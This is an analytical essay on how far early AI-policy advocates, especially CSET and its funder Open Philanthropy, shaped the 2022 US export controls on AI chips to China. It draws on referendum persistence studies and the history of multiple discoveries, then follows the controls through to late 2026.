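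The choice of cases can mislead even when every witness is honest. Suppose advocates name 100 gaps, and governments fill 30 of them within ten years for their own reasons. The advocates can truthfully publish a list of 30 safeguards that they called for before anybody acted. The list would look the same if their work had caused all 30. To judge whether the advocates had any effect, a reader needs to know about the 70 gaps that stayed open and how often governments fill comparable gaps that no advocate named. If that rate is also 30%, naming the gaps achieved nothing. If it is 10%, the advocates may have tripled it, though they may also have been good at picking gaps that governments were about to notice.

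### What happened to policies that narrowly lost

Evidence from many cases is scarce because researchers seldom find two sets of policies that differ only in whether an early push succeeded. Close referendums come near to providing that comparison. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, compiled records of more than 800 state policies that American voters decided by narrow margins since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract of his paper on them.

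Freitas-Groff used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. A ballot measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, and the weather on polling day might have reversed either result. If the two groups' later histories differ, the likely reason is that one group passed and the other failed. The main comparison covered votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold.

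Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. The two groups would have converged if most narrow losers had soon passed anyway. Many of the losers that did become law did so within the first few years or decades, after which the gap closed only very slowly.

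Freitas-Groff found the data most consistent with an explanation based on falling salience, meaning that people stop paying attention. A referendum brings public interest in a subject to a peak. When interest fades, few people care enough to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed, even if most voters would now prefer the opposite. Policies that attracted more interest outside the campaign persisted somewhat less. Coate and Morris had proposed that a policy's beneficiaries adapt to it and so become willing to pay more to keep it. For example, a farmer might buy land because of a subsidy and then have more reason to defend the subsidy. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies built up their own support through such adaptation.

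These results contradict the assumption, common among people who estimate the value of lobbying, that a win brings a law forward by about five years. One analysis of ballot initiatives assumed four years for each. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated that the Clean Air Task Force had brought regulation of American coal plants forward by 18 months, but called the figure highly uncertain. It also estimated that the Coalition for Rainforest Nations had brought an international scheme against deforestation forward by at least a year and most likely two.

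Such figures are informed judgements about one campaign, and they assume the policy would have come anyway. If measures that narrowly lost are any guide, that assumption is often false. A gap of 40 percentage points that lasts for a century gives the average measure 40 extra years in force, eight times the five years usually assumed. Freitas-Groff's own estimate was at least 100 extra years, but it projects the trend well beyond the century covered by the data. The short figures may also be a rough allowance for other doubts, such as whether a law will still matter in 20 years. Freitas-Groff accepted that such doubts might justify using 50 years instead of 150, but not five or ten.

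A study of local votes seems at first to favour the shorter figures. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) examined 1,640 referendums on preserving open land that American towns held between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, towns where a measure narrowly failed held about 0.47 more referendums than towns where one narrowly passed, and approved about 0.28 more. This suggests that some towns tried again after a narrow defeat and succeeded within five years.

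The two studies cover different kinds of policy, but their results are consistent. A quarter of the policies that narrowly lost in the towns recovered within five years, and somewhat under 40% of those in the states were in force after a hundred years. It looks as though defeated policies that recover usually do so fairly soon and most of the others never do, so an average speed-up of a few years describes neither group well.

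The earlier speed-up examples assumed that a government acts at a steady yearly rate, so it always acts eventually. Early adoption gains more protection if some governments would never act. Suppose a safeguard matters for ten years, and that 40% of governments which reject it will adopt it after an average wait of five years, while the other 60% never will. Getting it adopted at once would then gain about 7.7 years of protection on average, compared with 4.3 years if all of them would adopt it after the same average wait.

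The referendums may even understate what early advocates contribute. After a narrow defeat, the people who wrote the measure can try again, as the towns did, but if nobody had proposed it, there would be no one to try again. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points if its backers would otherwise never have tried, compared with about 40 for winning a vote that was already going to happen.

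### From referendums to executive action

An AI safeguard differs from a typical referendum in ways that mostly weaken the comparison. Close votes are on questions that divide people. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after a century for measures with more than 55% support, because more of them would have passed eventually anyway. A safeguard that defence officials and both parties want is more like those measures. Failed bills in Congress also often came back in a weaker form, so winning a vote may affect how strong a law is as much as whether it exists. The data also include too few measures on any one subject to show whether technology rules follow the same pattern as other measures.

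Officials created the US chip controls and the American testing institute without a vote, and they can change them without asking the public. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In May 2026 Trump dropped his own draft order on cybersecurity and AI, and Axios (2026) reported that this left industry and officials scrambling to work out what would come next. Most executive orders are more durable. Researchers have found that presidents repeal them even less often than legislatures repeal laws, though this does not show whether another president would have issued the same order a few years later.

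AI rules may also be less persistent than old state laws, which survive because people forget about them. Companies, foreign governments and rival officials watch AI rules closely and have money at stake in them. If policies last because people stop paying attention to them, continued attention should make it easier to repeal existing AI rules and to introduce missing ones. That would make the advocates' head start shorter than the referendum figures suggest.

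New technology can also make a rule ineffective while it is still in force. For example, a ban on chips above a certain speed does little once engineers can get the same result from slower chips.

### Would somebody else have had the idea?

The history of science provides the strongest general argument that advocates merely came first. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber and concluded that they were the normal pattern in science. He argued that even discoveries made by one person would often have been multiples if other scientists had not dropped the problem when they heard that someone had solved it.

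A long list of multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, does not show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed this in 1963 with a thought experiment in which 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. By chance, several men reach for some apples and none reach for others. Such a list therefore isn't enough to show that others would have noticed the gaps in AI safety within a few years, as Merton's view implies. If they would have, early warnings tell us little about the importance of the people who gave them.

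| People who reach the same apple or discovery | Apples, by chance | Discoveries in Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Cannot be counted |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

Price's model, which treats discoveries as apples picked at random, predicts nearly the right numbers of discoveries made independently by two, three or four people. He chose the number of apples to fit the data, so only the pattern down the column counts as evidence. The surplus in the last row suggests that conditions did make a few discoveries especially likely. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found that similar chance models fit larger collections of discoveries. Price's model also leaves more than a third of the apples unpicked, and these represent discoveries nobody made. The evidence for inevitability therefore has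 the same flaw as a list of advocates' successes, because nobody can list the ideas that no one had.

Thinking of a safeguard is also not enough to fill a gap. A scientist can publish a discovery alone, but a safeguard needs an institution to pay for it and often a government to enforce it. Ten people could independently see the need for a safeguard without any of them having the power to provide it. Merton's evidence is therefore much more useful for estimating how soon somebody would have identified a gap than how soon anyone would have filled it.

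### Proposals waiting for an opportunity

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how ideas become law. He described three largely separate streams: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop, and political changes such as elections. A new policy becomes likely when the three meet, at a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so specialists need a proposal ready before one opens. Gill and her co-authors quote his description of the people who keep promoting proposals, sometimes for years, investing time, energy and reputation "in the hope of a future return".

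Kingdon's account supports the sceptics on timing. Advocates rarely open a policy window, and when a crisis or an election opens one, a government will probably act whether or not advocates have prepared. The account gives advocates more influence over the content of the policy, because officials in a hurry take what is available. How much the advocates added depends on what other plans officials could find.

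Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Before the health care reform of 2010, advocates and think tanks had worked out the main policies, solved many of the technical problems and given presidential candidates a workable plan. Supporters of a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions had also prepared for more than a decade, with broad backing from environmental groups and some large companies, yet their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mostly "dumb luck". A ready proposal improves the odds, but the success of one campaign does not show that its preparation caused that success.

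The example also shows how long the wait for another opportunity can be. An earlier attempt at national health care reform collapsed in the early 1990s, and about sixteen years passed before Congress enacted a reform. If advocates supply a plan that lets a government use an opportunity it would otherwise have missed, they speed up action by the time until the next opportunity, however little time the plan took to write. For AI that time may be short, because each alarming new model can create another opportunity. A sceptic who says officials would have acted anyway therefore needs to say which later event would have prompted them and what plan they would have had ready.

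## Would the United States have restricted AI chip sales to China in 2022 without early advocates?

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from much of the equipment it would need to make its own. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, listed nine changes in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Under the best-known change, companies needed a licence to sell China any chip above a certain performance level, and officials would normally refuse one.

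*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that level at 300 trillion operations per second and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered only chips that reached both figures. Large AI models train on many chips that constantly exchange data, while the chip in a games console mostly works alone, so the condition on data exchange let the rule cover chips in AI data centres without covering those in consoles.

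Chinese-owned factories also lost access to American tools for making advanced memory chips and advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. Foreign companies with factories in China could still apply for licences case by case. American citizens could not help run advanced Chinese production lines without a licence, and American suppliers could not freely sell parts to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking tools. The rule also covered factories outside the United States through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign goods that depend on American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, could no longer make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers.

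The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the restrictions by stating that China was using supercomputers and AI to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It does not mention AI accidents or systems that escape human control. These stated reasons and the omission are weak evidence of officials' motives, because the bureau's powers rest on national security and foreign policy, and anyone drafting the rule would have had to justify it in those terms.

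### What the government had already done

The United States was restricting chip sales for Chinese computers four years before CSET opened. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added four Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List because it believed their machines were used in work on nuclear explosives. American companies need a licence to supply foreign buyers on that list. The Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to such centres. CSET's own papers date the refusal to 2016, but the official notice is from 2015.

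The first Trump administration went much further. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. *The Missing Chips* (Bown, 2021) describes this as an attempt to starve Huawei of inputs, especially chips. The attempt failed at first because suppliers argued that goods shipped from factories in Asia were not American exports. In 2020 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei, and TSMC complied.

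The same administration listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It also pressed the Netherlands to restrict ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one of those machines to China. The administration also targeted AI directly. In January 2020, according to Bown (2020), it began requiring licences for exports of AI software that analyses satellite images.

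By January 2021, American officials had blocked processors for Chinese supercomputers, stopped foreign factories from supplying a Chinese company, and helped keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Most of these measures named particular companies. Nordin (2023) calls the Trump approach erratic and contrasts it with the 2022 rule, which covered the whole supply chain. Officials already had the legal tools but had not yet used them against China's AI industry as a whole.

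### What the advocates had proposed

CSET began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy to improve the advice policymakers received about AI (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). The sum was unusually large for this subject, as Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* shows. Two further grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million.

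Open Philanthropy did not mention export controls when it announced its grant to CSET. It worried about accidents and arms races, thought that a "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make both much worse, and listed premature regulation among the risks of the grant. It does not seem to have made the grant to bring about a chip ban, whatever CSET later did about chips.

CSET took a position on chips almost at once, when its director, Jason Matheny, replied on 10 January 2019 to the Commerce Department's request for comments on emerging technologies. Matheny (2019) advised the department to control the equipment for making AI chips. He advised against controlling AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define, and against controlling the chips themselves. As evidence on chips, he cited the Intel case, in which China replaced the missing Xeons with processors of its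 own design and built the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese chipmakers gained that money and valuable experience.

Two papers in 2020 developed the argument. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, called controls on chipmaking tools a high priority and wider controls on AI chips counterproductive for the time being. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, explained why controls on tools should come first. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell advanced tools, China could not make advanced chips and would have to keep importing them. The exporting countries could then refuse chips to China's military and surveillance services while selling to everyone else. If they cut off ordinary buyers too, those buyers would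 turn to Chinese factories and help them grow. Khan and Flynn estimated that controls on tools would reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), published in January 2021, the month Biden took office, was the fullest design. It set out eight options, with a flowchart for choosing among them, and covered tools, materials, design software, chips made abroad and the rental of computing power over the internet.

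The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, reached similar conclusions in its 2021 report. The lawyer Abdelhady summarises its advice as unilateral and multilateral controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, especially chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a member of the commission, so its report is not independent evidence of the need for controls. How far the commission belonged to the early advocates is also open to dispute. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, but a reader in a forum discussion titled *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* objected that plenty of people have done so without sharing the advocates' philosophy.

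The people behind these proposals then joined the government. The Wire China, a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, reports that Matheny, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, all from CSET, had joined the Biden administration by 2021, and that Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission, had too. They worked in the National Security Council and the White House science office. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the controls and credited him with getting the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree to them.

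### The rule in parts

The rule looks like a single decision, but its parts have different histories, and the advocates' share differs from one to the next.

| Part of the rule | Who had proposed it in public | What the government had done before | Without the advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking tools | CSET from 2019, the commission, other think tanks | Listed SMIC, pressed the Dutch over ASML | Very likely, perhaps later |
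| A ban on AI chips for all of China | Not CSET, which wanted civilian sales to continue | Refused chips to named supercomputer centres | Uncertain |
| Reach over foreign factories | CSET in 2021, as one option | Used it against Huawei in 2020 | Very likely, if the rule covered chips at all |
| Thresholds that pick out AI data centres | CSET in 2021, mainly for monitoring | Picked out buyers more than chips | Unlikely before ChatGPT |
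| A date in October 2022 | Nobody | Not applicable | Probably later |

Controls on chipmaking tools had the widest support. ITIF (2020), an established technology think tank, called for joint controls by countries with their own chip industries. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) surveyed a debate over tools in which some people already wanted to separate US and Chinese technology altogether and others wanted no restrictions. Any administration that wanted to control tools in 2021 would have had several plans to choose from.

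The details nevertheless look much like Khan's plan. He had recommended that officials presume against licences for Chinese-owned factories but be more lenient with American and allied companies' factories in China, and the rule made the same distinction. He had suggested denying China components for lithography machines as well as the machines themselves, and the rule restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers. One of his four possible cut-offs, 16 nanometres, was close to the government's, though this match is less significant because chipmakers switch to a different transistor shape at about that size.

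The argument for winning over allies was also similar. Khan wrote that by restricting its own toolmakers the United States would show "skin in the game" and so win over the Dutch and the Japanese. Three weeks after the rule came out, Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, used the same phrase, according to the transcript in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Estevez said that he kept hearing it from the allies, which may well be true, since it is a common expression. But Khan's position on the National Security Council's staff is enough to show that his ideas reached the people drafting the rule, even without the shared phrase.

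The rule also departed from the plan. Khan advised countries to impose such controls together or not at all, because American firms would otherwise lose business to foreign rivals. The administration acted alone in October 2022 and reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands the following January. Khan had also proposed checks on large purchases of cloud computing, since a Chinese company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy, but none of the nine changes covered such rentals.

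### The ban that CSET had argued against

The largest departure from CSET's earlier advice was the chip ban. In all four documents described above, from January 2019 to January 2021, CSET's staff advised against a broad ban on selling AI chips to China. Khan warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, and thought exports should continue for peaceful commercial purposes. Less than two years later, he was helping to run a policy that ended those exports for the most advanced AI chips.

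The published record does not show who changed the plan. According to The Wire China, officials received instructions to work on tool controls as early as the presidential transition, in the winter of 2020–21, and the plan grew to include AI chips. The former CSET staff may have changed their minds once they were in government. Their objection was always conditional, since Flynn had written that controls on chips could work if controls on tools came first. A rule that imposed both at once partly met that condition, because Chinese firms would find it harder to make substitutes. Or officials with no connection to CSET may have insisted on adding chips.

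The failure of narrower controls gave both groups a reason to support a ban on chip sales to all of China. After China's National University of Defense Technology was refused Intel chips in 2015, it kept buying them through shell companies and building supercomputers with them. CSIS concludes that when a government deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, the only realistic way to keep chips from its army is to stop selling them to the country. Matheny had drawn the opposite lesson from the 2015 refusal, that banning chips helps Chinese chipmakers. A defence official who had never thought about advanced AI could have concluded from the shell-company purchases, without any help, that a national ban was needed.

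CSET supplied some of the evidence for that step too. Its researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* uses this result to defend the ban. The finding undercut CSET's earlier advice, because if China's army could not yet find good substitutes at home, losing access to American chips would hurt it, at least for a while.

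The choice of chips is harder to explain without people who followed AI closely. If the government had worried only about nuclear and hypersonic weapons, it could have added more laboratories and supercomputer centres to the Entity List, as it had in 2015, 2019 and 2021. Instead, the 2022 thresholds targeted chips that work well in large groups. Khan's January 2021 paper had already singled out the chips used to train leading AI systems, in a passage headed as a proposal for AI governance. He wanted governments to track who bought them and to cut off anyone developing AI unsafely in ways that could set off "a race to the bottom".

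That passage is the clearest trace of early AI safety thinking in the chip papers, and Khan had close links with early AI safety thinkers. In March 2021 he co-authored *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review by an Oxford research group on AI governance. The chips listed in his proposal resemble those the rule later restricted. The rule left out the safety test and barred sales to careful and careless Chinese developers alike.

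### Foreign factories and an order of events

Advocates did not have to discover the foreign direct product rule. McGuire told The Wire China that outside analysts had noticed the weak point in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown the government had the legal tools to exploit it. In his 2021 paper, Khan cited the Huawei case as proof that the rule works, but recommended using it sparingly because it imposes American law on allies.

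American plans for China influenced the restrictions on Russia, so Russia is not a further precedent, even though its restrictions took effect first. At a Christmas party in 2021, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, asked why the government shouldn't do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. In February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States used the same rule against the whole of Russia, eight months before using it against China's AI industry. Sullivan's question places the decision to apply the controls to foreign factories before the end of 2021, well ahead of the events that people usually offer as triggers for the October rule.

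### Why officials acted, and why in October

Sullivan explained the aim on 16 September 2022, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the administration's outside advisers on the commission, who had recommended a lead of at least two generations. At a public briefing on 13 October, the bureau itself connected the new rule to Sullivan's remarks, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

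People who know the policy well disagree about why the United States adopted it. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes him and adds that many experts at the time expected progress to come from more data, larger models and more computing time. Estevez, by contrast, described the rule as purely a matter of national security. His examples were mostly military, such as better sensors, radar and precision weapons, and he listed AI further down. Dean Ball, who helped write the second Trump administration's AI plan, thinks the military purpose is a comforting story and the controls are really about economic competition.

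These accounts are compatible because several departments had to agree, and each could do so for its own reasons. Estevez had spent most of a 36-year career at the Pentagon, and his testimony is good evidence that a security official could support the rule without any interest in advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about where the rule came from, because he presented the rule as part of a review of China policy that he had announced in July 2022, while former officials say Biden had approved the controls by early that year.

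The controls were not published as soon as they were approved because Washington hoped to move together with the Dutch and the Japanese, and talks with them were slow. Meanwhile Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip so far, and officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missiles, warships and almost two hundred aircraft. One former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" and made steps already well under way more urgent, though the controls were not a direct response to it. That month the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

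Pelosi's visit probably changed the rule's timing by weeks, or at most a few months. The advocates influenced neither the visit nor Nvidia's production schedule. But only someone who believed that the next generation of chips would matter greatly for AI had a reason to treat the H100 as a deadline. Officials reached that view before the public had much reason to, since ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the rule.

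### Authors, suppliers or bystanders

The strongest claims for the advocates' influence come from critics in the left-wing magazine Jacobin. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) describes longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future, as key players in Biden's decision. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) goes further and concludes that the controls showed every sign of having been carefully directed by CSET. As evidence, the magazine cites the CSET staff who took White House jobs and their earlier writing.

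Later reporting supports a good part of this. Former officials describe Chhabra as an architect and Khan as one of the designers, and Gregory Allen of CSIS calls CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Allen works for a rival think tank and had no obvious reason to flatter them. But CSET had recommended the opposite of the policy's most drastic measure, which suggests that it did not direct the policy. The policy's aim also differed from that of CSET's funder. Open Philanthropy had warned against a single-minded pursuit of superiority, while Sullivan asked for the largest possible lead. People from CSET wrote much of the rule, but that does not show that CSET's programme, or its funder's, became American policy.

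A better account is that the advocates supplied a design to a government that had already decided to confront China. This explains why work on tools began during the transition, before the newcomers had started their jobs. It also fits Biden's instructions. He asked for the controls to be surgical, but told his staff to "go for the jugular" in the broader competition with China. Republicans in Congress welcomed the rule and wanted it to go further. Under this account, the advocates mattered as Kingdon's specialists do, because they had a proposal ready when politicians wanted one.

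But on AI chips, "supplier" understates the early advocates' role, because they helped to define the problem as well as the answer. As far as the public evidence shows, the wish to keep AI training chips from Chinese companies developed inside the White House after the administration took office in 2021. The staff there included several people who had spent years arguing that computing power would decide who led in AI. If Miller is right about the real cause of the controls, helping to define the problem was the advocates' largest contribution.

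It is also possible that officials heard the advocates but acted for other reasons. Every measure in the rule had a precedent that the advocates had not influenced, and China's military had given Washington plenty of reasons to act. This explanation is believable for the restrictions on chipmaking tools, because SMIC was already on the Entity List, China already couldn't buy ASML's best machines, and other think tanks had published similar ideas.

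The behaviour of America's allies is evidence against the idea that any government in Washington's position would have imposed the same controls in the same month. Japan and the Netherlands could see the same Chinese military build-up, and they controlled chipmaking tools that China could not replace. Both hesitated, then tightened their export rules under American pressure. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI but was obviously following in American footsteps. So a security motive alone did not produce early and sweeping controls. This evidence is imperfect, because Japan depends more on Chinese trade than the United States does and doesn't see itself as competing with China for world leadership.

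### Matheny on both sides

Matheny belonged to both the advocates and the security establishment. Before CSET he ran IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and was an assistant director of national intelligence. He had also worked in global health, helped found a charity that promotes alternatives to farmed meat, and spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre of concern about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy chose him because he combined its outlook with government experience "to a unique degree", and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

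His letter of January 2019 could have come from his background in intelligence or from his concern about AI safety. He wrote about American competitiveness, the intelligence uses of AI and the danger of democracies losing their lead, but not about runaway systems. An intelligence official with no worries about such systems might have sent the same letter, but an AI safety advocate would also have had good reason to use these arguments to persuade the Commerce Department.

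If Matheny had never thought about catastrophic risks from AI, he might still have recommended the same tool controls from inside the government. But he would probably not have received $55 million to start a think tank, and Khan, Flynn and Buchanan would have needed another place to spend two years on this subject. Without the early advocates' money, but with everyone's beliefs unchanged, Matheny would still have had his opinions and contacts, but most of the staff and detailed plans would not have existed. The advocates' most traceable contribution to the chip controls is therefore the research team they funded.

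Like Matheny, many of CSET's founding staff had security backgrounds, having worked at the CIA, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. Liza Tobin, who had no part in CSET's papers, handled China policy on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. Officials like her would have been in government with or without early advocates, and they knew what the previous administration had tried.

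### How much sooner, and how different

A reasonable estimate is that early advocates brought forward the controls on chipmaking tools by between nothing and one year. The administration wanted these controls from the start, both parties supported them, and other experts had published proposals. The advocates saved design time, because the CSET group had done the slow work of identifying which machines matter, who makes them and what China could replace before they took office. Even with that head start, the rule came about 21 months after the inauguration. A team without it might have needed several more months, or might have caught up during the long negotiation with the allies.

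Early advocates probably mattered more to the chip ban. Without people who already believed that computing power drives AI, the most likely prompt for a national ban would have been the public excitement over ChatGPT. If officials had started in January 2023 and, with the tool controls to build on, finished in nine months, the ban would have arrived in October 2023, a year late. If they had taken the full 21 months, it would have arrived in October 2024, two years late. The ban might also have come sooner, because the failure of the supercomputer listings might have led the Pentagon to demand one regardless of ChatGPT. Allowing for that, early advocates brought the ban forward by between six months and two years, with a little over a year as the best single guess.

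There is also perhaps a one in five chance that no such ban would have existed by the end of Biden's term. Nvidia, which was caught by surprise in 2022, would have had time to organise against it, and its sales in China would have been larger and harder to give up. After January 2025 the policy would have depended on Trump, who proved willing to allow chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

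Banning sales a year or more earlier kept fewer chips out of China than the length of the head start suggests, because Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800, modified chips that stayed within the limits, and sold them in China until the government tightened the rule in October 2023. A ban first issued in late 2023 might have avoided this loophole, or it might have had the same loophole and needed another year to close it.

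Without the CSET group, the rule that the same administration issued in late 2022 would very likely still have restricted advanced chipmaking tools, used the foreign direct product rule, and added more supercomputer centres to the Entity List. The chance that it would have barred sales of AI data-centre chips to all of China is perhaps between one in four and one in two. So the advocates probably made little difference to China's ability to build advanced chip factories, but a larger difference to how many of the best AI chips Chinese companies could buy in the first years after ChatGPT.

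A few documents could make these ranges much narrower. The most valuable would be the instruction that Biden's staff received during the transition. If Sullivan or Biden asked for tool controls before speaking to anyone from CSET, the estimated speed-up on tools would shrink towards zero, and further still if the outgoing Trump officials left behind a draft rule for the whole of China. For the chip ban, the first memo that added AI chips to the plan would be useful. If it came from the Defense or Energy Department and cited shell companies and weapons laboratories, that would suggest the ban was coming anyway. If Chhabra, Khan or Buchanan wrote it about the computing power needed to train future AI models, and the other departments objected to the cost, the estimate would move towards two years or more. Early drafts of the performance thresholds would also show whether the officials who proposed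 the limit on data exchange were thinking about AI models or simulated nuclear explosions.

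## Have the chip controls held since their designers left government?

Most of the people who designed the 2022 controls left government in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Their departure is a rough test of why the controls existed. The controls should have survived if security institutions wanted them for their own reasons, and weakened if they depended on a small group with unusual views about AI. By early December 2026, some parts were weaker and others stricter.

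| Part of the policy | January 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's most advanced AI chips | Banned from China | Still banned |
| The H200, one generation older | Banned | Licensed case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling it |
| Chipmaking equipment | Restricted | Restricted, with some stricter rules |
| Worldwide licensing of AI chips | Just issued | Gone, but five more countries need licences |
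| Renting AI chips in other countries | Mostly unregulated | Data centres must identify their users |

### What changed in 2025

In their last days in office, Biden's officials issued the AI diffusion rule, a framework for licensing sales of AI chips around the world. They feared that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the rule had to go, and The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department announced its end five days later. One would expect such a quick end if the rule depended on its designers, but it was also only four months old and unusually unpopular with the industry. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Pentagon, acknowledged that selling chips widely makes it easier for some to reach China, while restricting them leaves markets that Chinese companies might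 fill.

The older controls stayed in place. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 did not call for removing any of them and recommended new limits on the components of chipmaking machines. On 29 August the administration issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries. Khan's 2021 plan had been lenient towards American and allied factories in China, so on this point Trump's officials went further than CSET had asked.

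The administration also used export controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, noted that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage.

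### The H20 and the H200

After the Commerce Department tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Biden's officials left it legal, though they say they would eventually have banned it. Trump's administration banned it in April 2025. In August the administration lifted that ban and one on a similar AMD chip, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. A Trump official defended the outcome by pointing out that the H20 now needed a licence, which it had not needed under Biden.

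Trump then said he might allow a version of Nvidia's newest chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even with 50% removed, it would outperform the H100, the chip the October 2022 rule was timed to stop. Khan, who had left government by then, called unlimited sales of such a chip "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, an improved H100. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. A little over three years earlier, Washington had been hurrying to keep the H100 out of China.

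For months, hardly any Nvidia H200 chips arrived in China. In July 2026, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington had by then licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), and much of the remaining resistance came from Beijing. In August, China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

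Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. The small number of deliveries is therefore weak evidence of how strict American policy was, because China was turning away chips that Washington had approved for sale.

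### A new rule in November 2026

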